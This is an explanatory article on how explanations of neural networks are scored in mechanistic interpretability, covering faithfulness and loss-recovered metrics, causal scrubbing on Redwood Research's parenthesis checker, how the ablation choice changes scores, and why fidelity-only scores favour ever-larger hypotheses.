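# Scoring explanations of neural networks by fidelity alone or with a charge for length

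## What is being scored when an explanation of a network is scored?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose constants, called parameters, are set by training rather than by a programmer. Nobody has a written account of what the network's parts do, so researchers propose explanations and test them. An explanation (or hypothesis) here is a precise claim about which parts of a network matter for a behavior and, sometimes, what those parts represent.

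Two explanations of the same network can both look sound and still conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms for the same model that cannot both be right. Researchers score explanations to choose between them. Most scores start from fidelity, which is how closely the network's behavior or internal values match the original when a researcher keeps only what the explanation names. A fidelity-only score ignores the explanation's size, while a length-penalized score combines fidelity with a penalty for size.

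### A network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. A component's activations are the values it produces on a given input. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

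Every component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which every later component takes as input. A component can therefore influence any later one, including those several layers away (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*). For this reason, researchers draw the model as a graph in which the components are nodes and an edge runs from each node to each later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that remains a standard test case, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts roughly 32,000 edges, treating the three inputs of each head as separate.

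Researchers choose how finely to divide a network into nodes. The five models that Li and Subramani compare have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if a node is a head or an MLP layer, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if a node is a single neuron inside an MLP layer. A circuit of 200 nodes would therefore be about 85% of the smallest graph under the first definition, but less than 0.1% of any graph under the second.

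To learn whether a part of a network matters, researchers replace its activation and watch the output. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves its activations, and then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value. If the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which copying one activation, from layer 20 at the word "Tower" in an Eiffel Tower prompt, is enough to turn "Rome" into "Paris".

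The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model represents the language of the sentence, since both prompts name the same landmark.

Ablating a component means replacing its value to remove what it contributes. The new value may be zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on another input (resampling ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. They generally recommend values from another prompt, partly because these tend to keep the model closer to states it reaches in normal use. Using a different ablation can reverse the ranking of competing methods, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for this research.

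To apply the test to a whole explanation, researchers ablate everything the explanation leaves out and measure how much of the behavior remains. Causal scrubbing is a well-known, more demanding version of this test.

### Three kinds of explanation

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to its proposer, carries out a task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most parameters to zero, so that tasks would involve few connections. One task was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes, each much smaller than a head or layer, and 9 edges, each a single nonzero parameter. An early MLP layer computes a "quote detector" value, which is positive at any opening quote, and a "quote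 type" value, which is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening quote and copies the type to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

A sparse dictionary explains a network's activations rather than a task. Researchers build one with a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries, or features, from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. One feature became active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Their largest dictionary held 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues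 (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used a related method to divide a small language model's parameters, rather than its activations, into simple pieces, aiming for only a few to be necessary on any one input.

The remaining kind is a mathematical estimate of the network's output, or a proof about it. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of an untrained network over random inputs. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and taking the mean. Their algorithm produces an estimate without running the network on any inputs. It starts from a compact description of the input distribution (averages, covariances and, where more precision is needed, higher-order corrections) and uses the parameters to calculate how each layer changes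 that description. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. A proof gives a guarantee instead of an estimate, such as the lower bound on a small transformer's accuracy that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) derived in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

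### Measuring fidelity and size

For circuits, the usual measure of fidelity is faithfulness, which is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full network. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the margin by which the model favors the correct answer over the answer that fits the other prompt. N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If the margin is 5 for the full network, 1 for the empty circuit and 4 for the circuit under test, faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4. Khadka instead compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. The score is f = 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence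 after cutting every edge.

The two formulas share their endpoints but can give different values elsewhere. Some components reduce the margin for the correct answer, and a circuit that omits them can have a larger margin than the full network, which puts the ratio above 1. Khadka's version cannot exceed 1, because any departure from the original distribution counts as error. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also lists several values below 0 for circuits in GPT-2.

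Sparse autoencoders have their own measures. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of variance explained by autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. It also reports how much a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, changes when the autoencoder's reconstructed activations replace the originals. Other researchers convert this change into loss recovered, the share of the gap between a baseline loss and the network's own loss that the explanation closes. Variance explained and loss don't always change together. In the Qwen3 study, variance explained hardly differed between autoencoders with targets of 80 and 160 active features, but the model's loss was generally better with 160.

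Units of size are even less standardized. Circuit researchers tend to count edges. The common measure for sparse autoencoders is L0, the average number of features active at once, which doesn't include the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder has an L0 below 300 but 34 million dictionary entries. Wu and colleagues count arithmetic operations. To compare circuits made of different units, Mueller and colleagues convert everything to edges. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and a tenth of its neurons counts as a tenth of those edges. Circuits made of whole nodes do poorly under this rule, probably because each node adds many edges.

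Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three meanings of simplicity: the number of entities in an explanation, its description length (the bits needed to write it down in a fixed code), and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures may rank the same explanations differently. Counting entities also gives an intricate entity the same weight as a trivial one. A low score does not guarantee that a person will understand the explanation. Gao and colleagues mainly measure interpretability by the number of edges, but they call circuit size only a proxy and spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits to check what the parts did.

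### Four ways to use the two numbers

Once fidelity F and size have definitions, there are four ways to use them:

- fidelity alone: prefer the explanation with the highest F;
- a penalized score: prefer the highest F − w × size;
- a constraint: prefer the highest F at a fixed size, or the smallest size at a fixed F;
- the frontier: report every explanation for which no rival is both smaller and higher in F.

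Researchers commonly score explanations by fidelity alone. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that researchers typically test whether a set of components is sufficient for a behavior, without claiming to have found the smallest such set.

In the penalized score, the trade-off weight w is the gain in fidelity needed to justify one more unit of size. Sparse autoencoders learn by a rule of this form. Training minimizes the error of the rewritten activations plus a constant times a sparsity term, which is the same as maximizing fidelity minus a penalty. Templeton and colleagues use the total strength of the active features as the sparsity term, while He and colleagues use the number of active features.

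Constraining either loss or circuit size allows comparisons between networks. Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 on each task. They also varied the target, and at any given loss the circuits in their sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* fixes circuit size instead, reporting faithfulness first for circuits with 5% of the edges and then for a range of sizes.

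Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, argue for setting a minimum fidelity rather than combining fidelity and complexity in one sum. They reason that a statistician who fits a model to noisy data does not know the truth and has to balance fit against complexity, whereas an interpretability researcher has the exact network and so can require a certain fidelity and then minimize complexity. The argument is reasonable, but the user still has to choose the threshold, just as the user of a penalized score has to choose w.

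In practice the forms overlap. Khadka trained a program to remove edges from GPT-2 small. Its reward rises as edges are removed and falls steeply once faithfulness drops below a target. This is a penalized score, but the penalty is so heavy that the target works almost as a fixed constraint.

Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes rather than one, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot the curve. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 measures how far a method's circuits are from the full model across all sizes, with 0 as the best value. On a task in which GPT-2 small must work out which of two people receives an object, randomly chosen edges scored 0.75 and the best methods scored 0.02 or 0.03. The score rates a method of finding circuits, so a researcher can't use it to decide which circuit on the curve to accept.

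### A toy example

Suppose three circuits for the same task have 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, with fidelities of 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00.

| Edges | Fidelity | Score at w = 0.001 | Score at w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −9.00 |

By fidelity alone, the 1,000-edge circuit wins. With w = 0.001 the 100-edge circuit wins, and with w = 0.01 the 10-edge circuit does. The 10-edge and 100-edge circuits tie when

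0.80 − 10w = 0.95 − 100w,

which gives w = 0.15/90, or about 0.0017. The same calculation for the 100-edge and 1,000-edge circuits gives w = 0.05/900, or about 0.00006. The 100-edge circuit is therefore the best of the three for any weight between 0.00006 and 0.0017. Above w = 0.08 even the 10-edge circuit has a negative score, and the empty circuit, with fidelity 0 and size 0, beats all three.

Under a constraint, the best circuit depends on the limit. The 100-edge circuit is best if the limit is 100 edges or if fidelity must be at least 0.90. If fidelity must be at least 0.99, only the 1,000-edge circuit qualifies. All three circuits are on the frontier, since each gain in fidelity comes with more edges.

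Penalized scores and constraints are not always interchangeable. A fourth circuit with 90 edges and fidelity 0.82 would be on the frontier, because no other circuit is both smaller and higher in fidelity, and it would win under a limit of 95 edges. But no value of w would give it the best penalized score. It would need w below 0.02/80, or 0.00025, to outscore the 10-edge circuit, and w above 0.13/10, or 0.013, to outscore the 100-edge circuit.

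The same arithmetic applies to published results. For a task in which GPT-2 small must supply the pronoun "he" after a man's name, Khadka reports a circuit of 628 edges with faithfulness 0.997 and, after a short round of further training, one of 390 edges with faithfulness 0.995. The larger circuit scores higher on fidelity alone, but the smaller one scores higher under a length penalty if w, the penalty per edge, exceeds 0.002/238, or about 0.000008.

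## How is a fidelity-only score computed?

A circuit is fairly easy to score because it lists only the parts that matter. Many explanations also state what those parts represent, and deleting everything else does not test that claim. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 write-up by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, introduced a test for such explanations.

### Causal scrubbing step by step

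The researcher starts with a dataset and a quantity to explain, usually the model's average loss. The correct labels count as part of the input and the loss calculation as part of the network, so the whole computation is one function f with a single number as its output. A hypothesis about f consists of:

- **G**, a graph of the network's computation. The researcher may redraw the network, for instance by splitting a sum into terms or merging several components into one node, as long as G matches f on every input in the dataset.
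- **I**, an interpretation graph. Its nodes compute simple features, such as whether the first number in the input is greater than 3.
- **c**, a correspondence that assigns each node of I to a node of G. Where an edge joins two nodes of I, an edge must also join their counterparts in G.

Any node of G without a counterpart in I is unimportant under the hypothesis.

Redwood Research's example is a small network that takes three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, along with a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C process the numbers, and node D combines their outputs into a prediction. The hypothesis is that A computes whether z1 > 3, B computes whether z2 > 3, and D computes whether at least one of these is true, while C and z3 are unimportant.

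If the hypothesis is right, two kinds of replacement should leave the loss unchanged. A researcher can replace an activation with its value on another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have z1 > 3, so A's activation on the second can replace its activation on the first. The researcher can also replace anything that is unimportant under the hypothesis with its value on any input. This applies to C and to the z2 and z3 that feed into A.

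Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements in the same run, working backward from the output:

1. Draw a random reference input from the dataset. Its label is the one used to calculate the loss.
2. Find the nodes that feed into the current node. For each one with a counterpart in I, draw a new input on which the counterpart has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the unimportant nodes that feed into the current node, draw one random input and take all their activations from it.
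4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each important node, with its newly drawn input as the reference, until the recursion reaches the network's inputs.
5. Compute forward from the sampled values to the output and record the loss.

The average over many such runs is the scrubbed loss.

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), with the label "true". For D, the algorithm might draw (1, 9, 2), which also has at least one of its first two numbers above 3. A's feature is false on that input and B's is true, so the algorithm draws an input with z1 ≤ 3 for A, perhaps (2, 8, 5), and one with z2 > 3 for B, perhaps (7, 4, 0). C runs on a random input. A runs on z1 = 2, with z2 and z3 taken from another random input. None of the reference input's numbers now affects the prediction, but if the hypothesis is correct, the prediction should still be "true".

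*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, proves that this procedure scrambles the inputs as much as possible while every node of the interpretation graph still receives its usual distribution of values. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later doubted that anything simpler would have worked, because scoring the whole explanation with a single number requires making every replacement at once. The full test is often impractical, however, because the number of paths through a network grows exponentially with the number of layers, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024).

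### From a loss to a percentage

A scrubbed loss of 0.5 means little until a researcher compares it with something. Redwood Research converts it to a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model) × 100%

L_model is the network's ordinary loss. L_shuffled is the loss after randomly reassigning the labels among the inputs without changing the network's outputs. The score is 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged and 0% if scrubbing raises it as much as shuffling does.

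The shuffled loss represents complete ignorance about the network. Someone who knew nothing about how it works could still propose that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs. Any output could then replace any other, so the scrubbed loss would equal the shuffled loss. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is worse than the loss of a sensible uninformed guess, but they chose it because they want to explain why the model makes its particular guesses. They also warn that the percentage can be negative or exceed 100, and is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

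### The parenthesis checker

Redwood's researchers tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each, and on the test data it is right 99.99% of the time, with a loss of 0.0003. A head's name gives its layer and its position in the layer, both counted from zero. The explanation had three claims:

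1. Only heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 pass important information directly to the output. The first two check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and closed ones. Head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the first position in the string, where head 0.0 has stored the overall share of open parentheses.
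3. Head 2.1 uses information from every position, namely whether the nesting depth, counted from the right, is negative there.

The shuffled loss was 4.30. With all three claims in the hypothesis, the scrubbed loss was 1.22, so the loss recovered was (4.30 − 1.22)/(4.30 − 0.0003), or 72%.

| Claims in the hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Loss recovered with 0.573 as the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
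| 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

The score falls as the claims accumulate because each one permits more replacements. The last hypothesis mixes activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run, and any inaccuracy in a claim adds to the loss. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong, either because it missed some pathways or misidentified some features. A high score did not rule out such errors. An early version of claim 1 left out the check on the first parenthesis and still recovered 88%. The researchers could tell that something was missing only when adding the check raised the score to 93%.

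The last column of the table uses a different baseline. In this dataset 26% of the strings are balanced. Someone who knew only that, and gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced, would have a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573.

This is less than half the scrubbed model's 1.22. On Redwood's scale, the constant guess would recover 87% of the loss, even though it doesn't depend on the parentheses.

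The shuffled baseline is high because the model gives nearly all its probability to one answer each time. After shuffling, that answer disagrees with the label about 39% of the time, and each confident mistake adds about 11 to the total loss. With the zero point at 4.30, even poor predictions can recover most of the distance to 0.0003.

One of the researchers later agreed that the write-up should have included the constant guess, but argued that the 72% explanation was still meaningful. Scrubbing preserves the spread of the model's outputs, so the scrubbed model is as confident as the original and is penalized heavily for its mistakes. The researcher expected that rescaling its outputs would make it much better than a constant guess, but reported no test of this. The accuracy figures give the idea some support, since the scrubbed model was right on 82% of strings and always answering "unbalanced"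 would be right on 74%. Tao Lin, who wrote the project's software, replied that the team shouldn't expect anyone else to care about numbers worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification.

### Scores for circuits

The faithfulness formula for circuits has the same structure as loss recovered, with the empty circuit as its baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) pairs faithfulness with completeness, which the researcher computes by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. Completeness should be close to 0, because a high value would mean that the rest of the network can do the task without the circuit.

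Some researchers leave out the baseline and divide the circuit's margin by the full network's. In the earlier example, with margins of 4 and 5, this gives 80% instead of 75%.

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes. Some want to find the parts that help the network do the task, and for them a value above 1 is good. Others want to find every part that affects the behavior, including those that make it worse, and for them a value above 1 is an error. Mueller and colleagues compute a separate summary for each purpose.

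The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence suits the second purpose, because it ignores which answer is correct:

D(p_N ‖ p_C) = Σ p_N(t) log [p_N(t) / p_C(t)]

The sum runs over every possible next token t. Suppose the full network gives "Mary", the correct name, a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2, while the circuit gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The circuit is better at the task, because its margin (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) is 2.20 compared with the network's 1.39. If the empty circuit has a margin of 0, faithfulness is 1.58. The KL divergence is 0.044, so the circuit's improvement counts as a small error.

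Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, average this divergence over prompts and negate it, so that higher is better. The resulting score has no natural zero point for a bad circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore compares each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. All 75 of its circuits ranked above their random sets. *CircuitKIT* makes a similar comparison, but reports how many standard deviations separate the circuit from the random average. Beating random edges is easy, however, and a circuit can do so while missing much of the mechanism.

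### Scores for sparse autoencoders

For a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can measure fidelity without running the rest of the network. If x is an activation vector and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, the error is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over many tokens. *Aligned Training* (2026) converts this to explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − μ‖²

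Here μ is the average activation, so an autoencoder that always returned the average would score 0.

A small reconstruction error can still do a lot of damage if it affects a direction that later layers depend on. Researchers therefore also splice the reconstruction back into the network and measure the loss on next-token prediction. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, defines

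loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the network's own loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is the loss after setting the activations to zero.

The score also depends on the baseline. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports only the increase in loss, H* − H_orig, which for GPT-2 was 0.081 from a starting loss of 3.958. If zeroing the activations raised the loss to 10, that autoencoder would recover 98.7% of the loss. If zeroing raised it only to 5, the same autoencoder would recover 92.2%. Almost any reconstruction will therefore look good at a layer the network depends on heavily. The raw increase avoids this problem but gives no scale for judging whether 0.081 is large.

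Even a good score after splicing is weak evidence that the features are meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose dictionary vectors could move only slightly from their random starting values during training. These versions closely matched the fully trained ones on loss and KL divergence, and sometimes beat them.

### How the ablation changes the score

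All the circuit scores depend on what replaces the missing parts. Chan and colleagues argue for using activations from other inputs. In their view, calling a component unimportant usually means it carries no relevant information about the current input. Setting the component to zero or to its average tests a different claim, that the network would work equally well without it.

They give the example of a network that normally relies on modules M1 and M2 but has learned to use M3 whenever M2 is switched off. Zeroing M2 activates M3, so M2 appears to do nothing. Replacing M2's activation with one from another input leaves M2 switched on but carrying the wrong information, so performance drops, which shows that M2 matters.

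Miller and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. Its task is to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full network's margin. They had replaced whole nodes with averages, except at the token positions that the circuit specifies. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test:

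- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. With edges and specific positions, which is the closest match to the circuit as its discoverers described it, the median was well over 100%.
- Using activations from other prompts instead of averages gave lower scores.
- Ablating at every token position also gave lower scores.
- Computing the averages from a larger set of prompts gave higher scores.

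They argue that the ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest case is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit has to include that edge if ablation sets it to zero, because this destroys the information, but can leave it out if ablation resamples its value from another input, because this changes nothing. Earlier researchers had tested three search algorithms that relied on resampling, but used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and all three seemed to fall short. All three scored perfectly when compared with the circuit that resampling requires.

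The choice of ablation can also change which of two circuits scores higher. Geng and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, so that size could not explain the result, and judged them by their answers on unseen prompts. For variants of a circuit that picks a later year, the KL score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. The comparison favors resampling somewhat, because the test on unseen prompts also used it. Still, the errors under zero ablation were large, as the circuit ranked higher in those pairs was on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

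Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the artificial signals that the remaining components receive. For each of 100 wrongly ranked pairs, they tried restoring the network's genuine signals on up to 50 sets of excluded connections. In 96 of the pairs, at least one set corrected the ranking. But a researcher who doesn't already know which circuit is better could not use this method to choose between them.

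An explanation that scores well on one test can also score poorly on a stricter one. Gao and colleagues scored their circuits with average activations, and found in early experiments that even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy.

### Errors that cancel

Most of these scores are averages over many inputs, and they depend on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose a network has margins of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and a circuit has margins of 3 and 1. Averaging the margins first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in the name-completion circuit, where taking percentages first gave substantially higher scores. Scores on individual prompts varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched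 the network on average but differed from it on many individual prompts.

Averages can even give a false hypothesis a perfect score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* constructs a case in which a model should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always −1 or 1. The model adds them correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number. Scrubbing replaces that number with one from a random list:

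- Half the time the number stays the same, and the error is 2.
- A quarter of the time a 1 becomes −1, which cancels the extra 2, and the error is 0.
- A quarter of the time a −1 becomes 1, and the error is 4.

The average is still 2. With a shuffled baseline of 6, the false hypothesis recovers (6 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 100%.

Redwood's researchers saw a related effect in the parenthesis checker. A version of claim 3 recovered 77% of the loss. When the researchers made the claim more specific by sampling parts of head 2.1's input separately, the score rose to 84%, although a more specific claim should be harder to satisfy. Mixing parts from different strings had diluted signals that would otherwise have led the model to a wrong answer. The researchers did not regard the improvement as legitimate.

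One remedy is to compare losses input by input. In the addition example, scrubbing changes the error by 2 on half the inputs, so the average absolute change is 1, and the false hypothesis no longer looks perfect. Commenters on *Practical Pitfalls* proposed both this measure and the KL divergence between the original and scrubbed outputs.

Chan and colleagues decided against comparing full outputs. They argue that an explanation would then have to account for any noise that drives part of a network's behavior, even in an untrained network that does nothing interesting. One commenter objected that a component with no net effect on one dataset may matter on another. The addition example supports this objection. If the last number ranged from 0 to 9 instead, scrubbing it would raise the average error from 2 to about 3.7, and the hypothesis would fail.

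### Doubts about what "loss explained" means

A few months after publishing causal scrubbing, Shlegeris wrote in a comment on the post that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret its scores. He called this a substantial mistake and credited Lin, among others, with pressing the point. He wrote of the team's results, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He thought a middling percentage could come from an explanation that was basically wrong, or from one that was mostly right but missing various minor factors. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but the team's scores were too low for that.

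Shlegeris proposed using the score as a target when searching for explanations, then judging the result by whether it helps with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that make the network fail or telling apart different mechanisms it uses. In a later review, he still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation accounts for, "by a pretty large margin". Redwood had by then abandoned interpretability research, partly because its explanations had scored so poorly.

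## Why do fidelity-only scores favor ever-larger hypotheses?

When an explanation recovers only 72% of the loss, as the full account of the parenthesis checker did, a researcher can either find and fix the mistake in it or claim less, by conceding that more of the network matters and leaving those parts alone. Both can raise a fidelity-only score, and the second always will if the researcher concedes enough of the network.

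In this argument, the size of a hypothesis is the amount of the network it leaves untouched, which researchers can count in edges, heads or token positions, and not the length of its wording. "Everything matters" is the largest possible hypothesis, even though it takes only two words to state. The three claims about the parenthesis checker took longer to write down than one claim, but together they left less of the network untouched.

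### The argument

In causal scrubbing, Redwood Research treats a hypothesis as a blacklist, so the test may swap any activation for another unless the hypothesis rules the swap out. This leads fidelity-only scores to favor ever-larger hypotheses.

1. Marking another part of the network as important, or drawing a finer distinction between inputs, rules out some swaps. A larger hypothesis therefore permits fewer of them.
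2. The hypothesis that every part matters, and that every difference between inputs matters, permits none. The scrubbed network is then the original network, so the loss recovered is 100%.
3. Let B(k) be the highest fidelity that any hypothesis of size k or less can reach. All of these hypotheses also have size k + 1 or less. B(k + 1) is therefore the maximum over the same candidates plus some new ones, so B(k) ≤ B(k + 1).
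4. Someone who searches for the highest fidelity can never lose by allowing larger hypotheses. If nothing smaller is perfect, the search ends at the whole network. (This assumes that a value above 100% counts as an error and not as a bonus.)

Circuits behave the same way, since the full network always has a faithfulness of 1. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) gives this as the reason 1 is the best possible value.

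Anyone can propose that all of a network matters without studying it. A commenter on Redwood's post called this the null hypothesis, the state of knowing nothing about the model. But a score of 0% on Redwood's scale also stands for knowing nothing, so a person who has learned nothing can score 0% by saying that nothing matters or 100% by saying that everything does.

### Additions that lower the score

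The third step is about the best hypothesis at each size, so an addition can still make a particular hypothesis worse. Suppose a network has three edges, A, B and C, which add 3, 2 and −1 to the margin for the correct answer. The full network's margin is then 4 above the empty circuit's.

| Edges kept | Margin gained | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
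| C | −1 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| A, B | 5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| A, C | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B, C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A, B, C | 4 | 1.00 | 0 |

Adding C to a circuit that contains only A doubles the circuit's distance from 1. Even so, the best circuit with at most two edges does as well as the best with at most one, and the full network does better than both.

Edge C is inhibitory, and real networks have components like it. A model may use a rule of thumb that works only some of the time, along with other components that suppress it. On a dataset where the rule always works, the suppressing components only hurt performance, so an explanation that omits them makes the model look better than it is. Redwood Research cites GPT-2 small's circuit for completing names, where some heads make the right name less likely. The overestimate can offset the performance lost through other omissions, so an incomplete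 explanation may seem complete.

Comparing outputs input by input doesn't solve this problem. In a discussion under the causal scrubbing appendix, one participant described a model that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). A circuit with a single sin(x) matches it exactly on every input but leaves out two of the three components.

Swapping two correlated activations independently can also raise the score. The variance of a sum is

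Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y).

If two noise terms each have variance 1 and always take the same value, their sum has variance 4. If a hypothesis treats them as unrelated, the test draws them from different inputs and the variance falls to 2. When the noise hurts performance, the scrubbed model does better than it should, and a hypothesis that leaves less of the network intact gets the higher score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* finds that errors that cancel generally arise when the network itself has a fairly high loss on the test data, because a wrong hypothesis can then reach a similar loss.

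Fidelity on a single input can vary greatly as a circuit grows. Wu and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model must choose between singular and plural verbs. For each prompt, they kept the edges with the highest estimated importance. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance between faithfulness and 1. On one prompt, it was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to around 80 as the circuit grew.

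The researchers trace such extreme values mainly to the division in the formula. On some prompts the full network barely favors either verb form, so the denominator is close to zero. If the full network shifted the verb probabilities by 0.001 and the circuit shifted them by 0.081, unfaithfulness would be 80, although the two shifts differ by only 0.08. Consistent with this, prompts on which the full network had a small effect tended to have worse unfaithfulness but smaller raw gaps. To get a readable curve, the researchers defined "pessimistic unfaithfulness" as the worst value at a given size or any larger one. It cannot rise with size, because larger sizes leave fewer values to take the maximum over.

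These swings are consistent with the third step, because the ranking produces only one circuit at each size, which may not be the best. The 31-edge circuit is still available when more edges are allowed.

A wider range of prompts also requires more edges. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different edges for differently worded prompts on the same task. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges, and the one for "The teachers the parent" had 754. Their reported overlap works out to about 164 shared edges. On the second prompt, the full network favored the correct verb form by 0.12 in probability, but with only the first prompt's circuit it favored the opposite form by 0.22. A circuit containing both would have about 1,300 edges, and other wordings would probably add more, but a fidelity-only score does not penalize the added edges.

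### How a hypothesis about induction heads grew

In Redwood's second test case, researchers widened a hypothesis step by step and then decided to stop. They studied induction in a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Induction means that if a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, the model predicts B. For example, if a passage mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the model should predict "ley". The researchers used the attention patterns to pick out heads 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads and head 0.0 as one that mostly attends to the previous token.

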